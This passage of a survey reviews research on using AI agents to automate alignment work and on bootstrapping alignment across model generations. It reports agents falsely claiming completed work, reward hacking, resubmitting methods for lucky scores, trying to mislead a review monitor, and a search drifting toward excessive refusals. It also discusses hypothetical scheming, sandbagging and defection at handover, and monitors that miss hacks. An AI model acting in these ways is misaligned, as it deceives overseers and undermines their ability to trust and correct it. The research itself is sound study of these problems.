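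The argument about speed holds only as long as people add something that the AI lacks. If they no longer did, a developer who kept people involved would be slower than one who didn't, and the case for co-improvement would rest on safety alone. Li and colleagues, whose team includes Weston, tried to measure what people currently add.

There is no set procedure for creating a benchmark, a set of problems that measures what AI models can do. An agent built on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to create one for research agents, with ten problems, and revise it over ten rounds. The agent was not retrained. In each round, Muse Spark and a weaker model tried to solve the problems, and five automated reviews checked the benchmark for faults. The hardest version that passed all five became the starting point for the next round.

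The problems were reviewed because a low score can mean that a problem is broken or impossible. Reviewers also found faults that high scores hid. In one version, files meant as neutral evidence gave away the answers. In another, the agent cited a chapter of a statistics book but had saved only a university home page.

Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave at the start, then tested the best version of each benchmark on Claude Opus 5, which had not been used in the process. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

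| Human direction | Benchmark | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | One that the agent chose itself | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Rebuttal Bench | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Rebuttal Bench | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Graveyard Bench | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Graveyard Bench | 84.4 |

The question in Rebuttal Bench is whether an author's reply really answers a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether an assistant will propose a research idea that has already failed.

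The drop from 98.0 to 83.1 is hard to interpret because the agent working alone built a different benchmark, and did so only once. It is fairer to compare one sentence of instruction with detailed instructions for the same benchmark. The detailed instructions lowered Opus 5's score by 17 points on Rebuttal Bench and by 6 on Graveyard Bench. Each score averages ten problems, so one problem could account for the 6-point drop, but the 17-point drop would take at least two. The person supplied the instructions and the sources together, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped.

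A third benchmark, in which the solver has to repair code that trains a model badly without producing an error message, allowed a cleaner test of human advice. After five rounds the agent had stopped making progress, and Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues split the run into two branches. In one, a person told the agent to set problems that take several hours, to use complete code repositories instead of excerpts, and to grade solutions by whether the original bug still occurred. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best benchmark from that branch, compared with 88.1 in the branch without advice. A model that was not involved in the process scored 48.8 with advice and 83.8 without it.

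The advice is the most likely explanation for the difference, because both branches had the same history, but with only one run of each, luck could account for part of it. The advice was short and didn't cover what to measure. Giving it required someone who could look at a stalled project and see why the problems were too easy.

A harder benchmark is not always a better one, and the evidence for quality is weaker. Muse Spark 1.1, the same model that had created the benchmarks, wrote the five reviews. A published example from Graveyard Bench suggests what such reviews might miss. The benchmark is supposed to give the solver a neutral goal and test whether it suggests a failed idea. In the example, the solver instead receives both the idea, which is to give farming households in rural Sri Lanka lockable boxes for pesticides, and the large trial that found no clear benefit. It only has to read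 the trial to say whether the result refutes the idea.

### What agents lacked when they worked alone

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied the opposite case, in which the agent got no scientific help. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it can handle. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result as if for a major conference.

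Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Engineering problems did not cause the rejections. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did not get stuck in an endless series of errors, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected that. Their first hypotheses also resembled the human authors' early ideas.

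They went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that what it had been looking for was impossible. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

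Automated reviewers also told the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the leap from a few failed attempts to a claim of impossibility. But the reviewers mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, never by starting again. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as perceptive. These reviews therefore don't show that an automated reviewer could supply the missing judgement.

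As in the stalled benchmark, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could do the work and knew that their results were poor, but did not change course in a way that helped. In the benchmark experiment, a few sentences from a person were enough to correct this. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether that would have rescued their two papers, so their results show that the agents needed help, but not how much.

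Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions with its developer's software, failed in much the same way. Stronger models have come out since, so the result applies to agents of mid-2026.

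A later test suggests that supplying the idea is not enough. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists from US national laboratories proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers, and agents tried to carry them out. The agents' papers were unreliable and incomplete because, much as in the two shadowed projects, the agents checked their work too leniently, rarely abandoned a failing approach and reduced the scope of the task without saying so. Giving them more time did not reliably help.

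Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. In Anthropic's alignment experiments, according to the French technology site Clubic, Claude's best proposal overtook those of experienced researchers within six hours on average. The score determines which approaches to drop, a decision the agents in the open-ended projects made badly.

### Checking what agents have done

Someone also has to find out how an agent got its results, and agents' own reports are unreliable. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites tests with the coding tool Claude Code in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message saying the work was complete.

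The alternative is to read the transcript, which takes a person a very long time. Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether models could do this reading. It contains 169 transcripts of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks, and each transcript includes reward hacking, such as adding the test data to the training data or reporting only the best of several runs. The model being tested has to identify which commands are part of a hack, and the median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is.

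Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, about 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks, and it found about 73% of the hacks. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 64.88 out of 100. Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and the other six models scored below 53.

A monitor this good would save reviewers a lot of reading, since they could start with a few suspicious commands. They would still have to read further, because it misses more than a quarter of the hacks. Every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, so the figures don't measure how often a monitor would flag a transcript without one and waste a reviewer's time.

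Most of the hacks are artificial as well. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so the researchers had another model insert hacks into 128 honest transcripts and adjust the later output to match. Only 41 transcripts contain hacks the agents came up with themselves. Hacks from future agents could be harder to find than either kind, especially if the agents try to hide them.

### Training assistants to work with people

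If human advice remains valuable, assistants should be good at taking it. Standard training with a checker does not teach this, because the model receives a complete description of each task at the start and no further input from a user. Real conversations with users are scarce and seldom come with a way to check the outcome.

Li and colleagues therefore trained models with simulated users, in a method they call AutoInteract. It works as follows:

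1. A model studies logs of real programmers working with coding agents. It learns how users typically react and writes profiles of different users, for example one who gives vague instructions and often changes requirements.
2. Another model plays one of these users. It takes a programming problem that already has automatic tests and reveals the requirements bit by bit, complains about bugs or asks for changes.
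3. The program keeps a conversation only if it is realistic, does not give away the solution and has the right difficulty. The model due for training must score at most 40% on the final request, and a stronger model at least 70%.
4. The model then trains by reinforcement learning to write the last reply, and the problem's original tests supply the reward.

The method retrains the model, whereas people only advised it in the benchmark experiment. It needs no new human feedback because it simulates the people and uses existing tests.

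For Qwen3.5-27B, the share of competition problems solved in conversation rose from 37.2% to 50.6%. Training on the source problems without the conversations raised it only to 38.0%. The model still solved about 61% of problems when given each one complete in a single turn, so the improvement was in its use of information that arrives over several turns.

Results on larger software projects were more mixed. The success rate rose from 34.9% to 38.5%, while ordinary training on the source problems lowered it to 27.1%. But the simulated users also had to correct the model more. Li and colleagues count each correction as 1 and each gentler nudge as 0.2, and the total rose from 2.91 per task before training to 3.44 afterwards. For a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 3.78 to 6.58, although that model also solved more than three times as many tasks.

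The training reward depends only on whether the final code passes its tests, so a model earns no more for needing fewer corrections. A developer who wanted to save researchers' time would have to reward needing fewer corrections directly. The simulated users here are also programmers, who can run the code to check whether it does what they asked, while an alignment researcher has no such test for whether an assistant's experiment answers the question.

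## AI agents that search for better alignment methods against a score

Some alignment problems can be tested automatically. If the aim is to make a model lie less under pressure, a program can ask the model the same questions before and after training and compare how often the model lies. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, teams of AI agents worked on such problems by proposing training methods, testing them and using the scores to choose what to try next.

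### A search that leaves the agents unchanged

The procedure is close to expert iteration. An agent proposes a method, runs it, receives an external score and builds on the methods that did well. Expert iteration would then train the model on its best proposals, but these studies keep the agents' weights fixed. Progress accumulates only in a shared record of code, scores and notes on failures, which the agents read before their next attempt.

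The model being trained is a second one, the target. Each proposal is a recipe for training it, and the experimenters are looking for the best recipe.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, suggest training future agents on the logs of earlier ones, which they note include all the failed ideas that published papers leave out. This training could make the search something like expert iteration.

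Si, Yang and colleagues tried both approaches in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). They built a system that turns a written research idea into code, runs it and returns the result. In one task, the ideas had to improve the training of a small model on maths problems, where standard GRPO reached 48.0%. For one search, they prompted frontier models, without training them further, for variations on ideas that had beaten this baseline and for some entirely new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search found a method that reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment. In a second task, the search cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record was 2.1 minutes.

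Si and colleagues then trained a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas, using the measured results as its reward. On the maths task, the average result rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. On the other task, the number of ideas that were one of two simple, well-known changes rose from 51 of the first 128 to 119 of 128 by the end of training. Ideas that the model had thought about for longer were more likely to fail to run, so training favoured simple ones.

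The two approaches used different models, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Still, a better average score does little for a researcher looking for one breakthrough. Anyone who trains agents on their own logs would also have to prevent the same narrowing.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The agents in the first study worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which Burns and colleagues had studied earlier. In this setup, a strong model learns from the labels of a much weaker teacher, which stands in for people who may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. The experimenters have the correct answers, so they can measure how far the student surpasses its teacher.

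Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses is better. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 at the teacher's accuracy and 1 at the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. For example, if those accuracies were 60% and 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would correspond to 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

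Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and shared its findings in a forum. A remote server held the correct labels and scored their predictions. After five days, or 800 hours of agent time, the copies had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

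The two people spent far fewer hours than the agents, perhaps 110 in total if they worked eight-hour days, and they were tuning existing methods. The result is therefore better evidence that many cheap attempts are valuable than that the agents are better researchers hour for hour.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It works roughly like this:

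1. The student, before any training, compares the two responses under several different prompts and in both orders. Its answers give a probability that each response is the better one.
2. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples, such as those where the teacher was unsure.
3. Bayes' rule combines the student's opinion with the teacher's label.
4. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its new answers help to correct them again. This happens twice.

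Suppose the teacher prefers response A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, while the student gives B a probability of 80%. The probability that A is better is then

0.2 · 0.7 / (0.2 · 0.7 + 0.8 · 0.3) ≈ 0.37,

so the corrected label favours B. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the result would be 0.69 and the label would stay at A.

Wen and colleagues could still understand methods like this, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. They expect that to change if agents optimise only for results, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

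### How well the methods transferred

The agents' search relied on correct labels, which the server needed to calculate the PGR. Nobody has such labels for fuzzy tasks such as judging research plans. Anthropic hopes that methods discovered on scorable tasks will also work on fuzzy ones. If they do, they could help train agents that judge fuzzier research.

Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They adjusted the methods' settings but did not add or remove components.

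| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Best method from the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | worse than the teacher alone |

The second method relied heavily on what the student could do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging programs than at judging mathematics. Even adjusting the settings would be harder on a task without correct answers, since nobody could see which settings worked best.

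At production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training infrastructure, the label-correcting method improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues trace this to the first step, where the untrained model had only weak preferences between the responses. In the example above, if the student gave B a probability of only 55%, the corrected label would still give A a probability of about 66%, so the method would mostly have repeated the teacher's labels.

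The Decoder, a technology news site, described the results as having "vanished in production". That description is fair for the one method Wen and colleagues tested, but they tried only a simple way to read off the model's preferences and think a better way might have worked.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix. For each, a team of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

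Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five then repeatedly proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't adjust the explanation afterwards. A monitoring model checked the code against the paper and the rules, which barred agents from using benchmark questions as training data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. A team continued until it stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

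Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap closed, which works like PGR except that 0 is the target's score before this training and 1 is a perfect score. They then combined these shares with a geometric mean. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 7.5% on a third, the ordinary average is 42.5%, but the geometric mean is ∛(0.6 · 0.6 · 0.075) = 30%. A method that leaves any benchmark at its baseline gets zero, so agents can't succeed by fixing only the easiest part of the problem.

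The table shows the best result for each failure, with figures from Chen and colleagues. For the seven failures that people worked on, the last column gives the time the agents took to beat the best human proposal.

| Failure | What the target model does wrong | Gap closed | Hours to beat the best human proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 0.0 |
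| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | |
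| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the original target.

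Chen and colleagues also tested the new methods with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model generates situations meant to bring out a particular behaviour, and a judge rates the worst response in each conversation. The new methods did better than no training on almost every failure. These results are stronger evidence than the hidden benchmark scores, because Chen and colleagues had used those scores to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

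### The comparison with 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals, spending up to eight hours on each. The experimenters implemented these proposals and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human proposal on all seven failures. For deception, the best human proposal closed 68% of the gap, and the agents' best method closed 82%.

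The researchers, however, never saw a score and could not revise a proposal after testing. An agent that left one benchmark at its baseline would see the resulting zero and could fix the problem in its next attempt, while a researcher who made the same mistake was left with the zero. Every human proposal for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, so their times in the table show only when the agents first scored above zero. The average time is 6.4 hours over all seven failures, and 8.6 hours over the four where at least one human proposal scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability.

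The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which could make it too high. For example, if one unchanged method were scored 150 times, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They recommend that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people then refine those methods.

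The best human and agent methods for reducing deception both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. They differed mainly in how they built the training examples. The similarity suggests that the agents' advantage came more from repeated testing than from a better basic idea.

Chen and colleagues found further support for this when they started 30 runs from the human proposals and 30 from the agents' own ideas. The two groups performed about equally well. Human direction had helped an agent that was creating benchmarks, but no measure of quality as reliable as the score here was available for that task.

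### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. To align future systems, developers would need weaker models to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 158 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The early version had already had some initial training with material relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

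Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures at once, because fixing one can make another worse. The score came from a Petri audit instead of public benchmarks. The experimenters rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. To keep each attempt quick, they allowed Sonnet 5 only to create training data, not to change the training method.

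Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 examples, from simple templates and public datasets.

Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But production training has to cover many behaviours that the audit did not measure, and Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. Sonnet 5's result was also the best of many attempts on the same audit that produced the final score, so the comparison with the released model probably makes it look better than it is. The experiment also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which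 models often undergo before release.

Despite these reservations, the experiment shows that a model can make measurable progress on aligning a slightly more capable one when it has a score to work with. The people who designed the audit and the rules still decided what counted as progress. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind on the capability index, so the result is little evidence about much larger capability gaps.

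### When parallel agents settle on the same ideas

Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point so that they wouldn't all try the same thing. These included using tools for examining a model's internals and changing how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine, without assigned starting points, soon concentrated on a few approaches, mainly ones in which a model learns from its own answers. It progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, although still almost three times the human baseline.

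Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. In earlier trials, they got worse results when they had to choose from a prepared list of specific ideas, many of which sounded sensible but failed in practice. Following a fixed workflow also made their results worse. Without one, they often ran a small experiment to test an assumption before committing to a full training run.

The second study found less benefit from different starting points. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams without human ideas, seven in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. They measured variety by the entropy of a team's recent methods, which was 0 bits if all of them belonged to one family and 3 bits if they were spread evenly over eight. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a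 shared idea. The difference was gone after about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of a team that takes 92% of its methods from one family and 8% from another. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference could be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, so chance may explain part of their result too. The problems also differ. The research literature already contains good methods for reducing jailbreaks, so agents that converge on one of them may lose little. The known methods for weak-to-strong supervision were poor, so agents that settled early on a familiar approach had more to lose.

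When agents converge on fewer kinds of idea, their score gains may also overstate the real improvement. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit the code for training or prompting a language model and keep every edit that raises a score. Over 500 rounds, the text of the edits stayed varied, but the number of different kinds of idea fell by 50% to 70%. After 300 rounds, the agents' own score had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as their results on separate tests.

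Those ratios are hard to interpret because a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on another. Comparisons between versions of the loop on the same tests are more informative. He and colleagues tried two remedies. One favoured kinds of edit that the agent had neglected and rejected near-copies of earlier ideas. The other checked a second test every ten rounds and undid recent edits if the two scores had diverged too much. For the final comparison, they used a third set of tests that had not been used in the search.

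| Version of the loop | Gain on the agent's own score, relative to the ordinary loop | Gain on the final tests, as a share of the gain on the agent's own score | Fall in the number of kinds of idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 100% | 41% | 68% |
| With more variety | 99% | 67% | 28% |
| With the second test | 95% | 62% | 55% |
| With both | 98% | 74% | 21% |

So more variety made the gains carry over better with almost no downside, even without the second test. But the ideas had to differ in substance, and making the model's output more random hardly helped.

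### How often the agents cheated

Agents in both studies sometimes tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the first study, some exploited accidental patterns in the data, repeated runs until one scored well by chance, or used the scoring system to learn about the correct answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these methods, and when they blocked one, the agents found others.

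To measure how often this happened, Chen and colleagues used Claude models to read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score. In others, it tried to get around the rules on training data or mislead the model that reviewed proposals. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the study reports.

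The true rate could be higher, since 39 is only the number the monitor caught, and even the best monitor on HackBench missed some hacks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning. That may not be true of future models, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

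Wen and colleagues recommend testing the final methods on entirely new datasets. Harder questions from the same kind of source are not enough, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also did well on them. Limiting how often agents could request a score helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten requests over hundreds of hours. With unlimited requests, the agents were in effect using the original test set to guide their search, so the results on new tasks are a better guide to the methods' value than the PGR of 0.97.

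### What a good score leaves open

Even without cheating, a method that scores high on one benchmark may do poorly on others that test for the same problem. The web version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a team that worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap; the negative figure means the model got worse.

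Combining several benchmarks improves reliability, but only to a limited extent. Chen and colleagues chose four methods from different parts of the leaderboard and audited them for deception. Lower audit scores are better, and the model scored 7.5 before training.

| Position on the leaderboard | Audit score for deception |
|---|---|
| Bottom | 8.1 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 |
| Middle | 5.4 |
| Top | 5.7 |

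The benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones, but the top-scoring method did no better in the audit than a mid-ranked one. Prompt injection was similar, with most of the improvement in the lower half of the leaderboard. Four methods for each failure are too few to tell whether further searching had stopped helping or was helping too slowly to detect.

A score also doesn't reflect side effects that nobody measures. Each method had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but the samples were so small that a method could lose roughly 11 points and still pass. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten together probably aren't, even though some of the comparisons share a baseline.

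Refusals were a bigger problem when agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring solution got 48 out of 100, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best solution that passed every check got 21.6. Of the 73 solutions the checks rejected, 69 failed because of excessive refusals. The experimenters had expected this and added a check for it in advance. Without that check, the agents' search would have favoured a model that looks safer because it is less helpful.

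Such checks are possible only for problems that someone has thought of. New or very rare failures have no benchmark, so agents have no score to search against. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier AI systems to predict which failures the next one is likely to have, so that researchers can build tests for them in time. They limited their study to measurable failures partly because, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, an automated researcher's mistakes can go unnoticed on tasks that are hard to supervise.

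## Using each generation of AI to help align the next

Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align a slightly stronger model when it trained an early version of Opus 4.8. Several AI developers hope to repeat this many times, in a process called bootstrapping, with each generation of AI helping people align and check the next until the systems are far more capable than any person.

In bootstrapping, an older AI system helps align its successor by doing research, such as building tests, looking for training methods and reading transcripts. The successor's abilities may come from more computing power, new data or a different design, whereas in iterated amplification each new model learns to imitate a group of older ones.

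### The argument as an induction

The case for bootstrapping resembles a proof by induction. The base case is a first system that people can trust to do alignment research, perhaps because it is still weak enough for them to check its work. The inductive step is that people working with a trustworthy system *N* can align system *N* + 1 and confirm that they have succeeded. If both hold, people can use the first system to align the second, the second to align the third, and so on.

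The step depends on three conditions:

- The capability gap must be small enough for system *N* to understand what its successor is doing. A test for deception is worth little if the new model can easily recognise and pass it.
- The successor must be at least as trustworthy as system *N*. If every generation is slightly less honest than the last, people could approve each step and still end up with a system they would have rejected at the start.
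- The checks must keep pace with development. Six months of testing doesn't help if the company finishes training the next model after three.

A mathematician proves the inductive step once, for every *N*. Nobody can do that for AI systems, so each handover needs its own evidence, and four successful handovers don't guarantee that a fifth will succeed. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes a similar objection to the plan, arguing that companies are relying on an untried technique to solve a problem whose difficulty they don't know.

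### From a minimal product to a replacement for researchers

Leike proposed the idea in *Alignment MVP* (2022), when he worked at OpenAI. A minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. He suggested that the equivalent for alignment would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. People may be unable to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but they might be able to build such a system.

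An AI system used to help align the next generation would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It would not have to be fully aligned either. It could be useful without internet access, and without revealing everything it knows, as long as it sometimes offered helpful ideas.

Leike's main assumption is that judging an alignment idea is easier than having one. A researcher could then ask a model for 100 ideas, or a million, and keep the best. He adds that if people can't recognise good proposals even with AI assistance, they won't adopt good proposals from other people either. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* replied that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards those that mislead the reviewer. This risk is greater with a million ideas than with 100, because a longer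 search has more chances to find a proposal that fools a fallible reviewer.

A few months later, OpenAI adopted the idea in its research plan, alongside training models on human feedback and training them to help people evaluate AI output. Under the plan, people would spend more and more of their time reviewing research done by AI systems, and those systems would work with them to make the next AI systems more aligned. As early evidence that AI can help with the reviewing, OpenAI reported that people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when the model also wrote criticisms of the summaries.

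OpenAI also said the base case could fail if the least capable model that can help with alignment research is already dangerous when it isn't properly aligned. People would then have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could get any help from AI.

In 2023 the company set a four-year deadline for the plan. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike discussed how a new team would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI in that time by building a trustworthy, human-level alignment researcher and using it to do the rest of the work.

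Leike has kept this goal at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says the task is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his team and that they trust more than themselves. If people could work out how to align superintelligence, he argues, so could a system with the same abilities. He expects that system to emerge through many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adjust their safeguards along the way. If models are still poor at judging which experiments are worth running, they could run many, pick out the interesting results and replicate them, but someone would still have to decide which results matter.

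Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, sets a more demanding goal in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He wants developers to be able to safely replace human safety researchers entirely and leave the alignment of later systems to AI. He suggests that a varied group of AIs doing this research might keep one another trustworthy. Since they would probably go wrong in slightly different ways, each could look for faults in the others, using lie detection or ordinary behavioural tests, and fix those it finds.

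Clymer also considers an AI that carries out six-month projects faithfully but plans to defect once it is in charge of building its successor. Its record would be perfect until the handover, so its past behaviour would not reveal the plan. He thinks developers might be able to detect the plan in the AI's thoughts, and that this is at least easier than making an AI behave well in situations very different from any it has met.

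### Carlsmith on how automation could fail

Carlsmith uses Leike's term for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building such a system can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would be such a system. Unlike Clymer's goal, this one allows people to keep supervising, perhaps by letting the research run and intervening only when they find a problem.

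He expects that AI systems capable of this work will exist before any system is capable enough to escape human control. He therefore worries mainly that developers could have a capable system and still fail to get safe, useful research from it. He groups the possible causes into three categories: evaluation, scheming and resources.

Evaluation can fail even if the AI has no hidden goals. The AI may appeal to the reviewers' biases or cheat on a test, or the reviewers may not know how to assess its research. Reviewers can judge the research itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer who can catch honest mistakes in an employee's code but would miss a bug the employee had hidden on purpose. Catching honest mistakes is good enough as long as the employer has reason to believe that the employee isn't hiding bugs.

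Researchers usually have that kind of evidence about their colleagues but often lack it about an AI. This weakens Leike's argument that people who can't judge an AI's proposals can't judge human proposals either. Reviewers could try to get evidence about the AI in other ways. For example, if they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would give them some reason to trust it on level 3. They could also examine the model's internals for signs of deception.

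Scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, undermines much of this evidence. A scheming model could do honest work on the problems that people can grade and sabotage the rest. It could also hold back its best ideas, which is called sandbagging. Carlsmith describes three ways to automate research despite this risk:

- The models may not scheme in the first place. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. Developers might also be able to use systems that have no long-term goals.
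- Developers may find ways to detect scheming or train it away.
- Developers may use a model that could be scheming, but only for research they can check thoroughly, while preventing it from doing harm in other ways. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would accept it only as a temporary measure, to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later systems.

The remaining failures are practical. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. Companies may not do the tedious engineering that any new use of AI requires, may not provide enough staff and computing power, or may run out of time. Carlsmith thinks that even with a trustworthy automated researcher, rushing the necessary research while capabilities were rising fast would be extremely dangerous, so he also wants developers to hold back capabilities.

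### How empirical research could help with conceptual research

Carlsmith thinks conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers a safety case must cover, is the hardest kind to evaluate. He thinks automating experimental research would help with it, because AI systems could run experiments on how to evaluate research.

For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on whether debate or decomposition helps people reach correct verdicts. They could also deliberately build models that scheme and test which tools detect the scheming. If some of these methods proved reliable, people could use them to judge conceptual work and to decide whether to trust the AI that produced it.

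Carlsmith admits that such methods are harder to test on conceptual questions, where nobody has an answer key and experts agree less. Researchers would mostly have to test them on questions with known answers and hope that the results carry over. They may not, since the best weak-to-strong method that Claude found on chat responses did far worse in programming than in mathematics, and those two tasks are much more alike than a chat response and a safety case.

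The plan also becomes circular if building the first trustworthy AI researcher requires major conceptual advances that people can't make alone, because they would need help from an AI they can't yet trust. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first system mainly requires more of the experimental work researchers are already doing. But someone would still have to combine the results into an overall judgement about whether the system is safe, which is partly conceptual work.

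A commenter on Carlsmith's essay still doubts that alignment research can keep up with capabilities research. Companies can measure progress in capabilities by something as simple as revenue and can recover from a failed attempt, whereas progress in alignment depends on human judgement and a serious mistake may be permanent. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however much effort goes into automating alignment.

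### Many small steps or a few large ones

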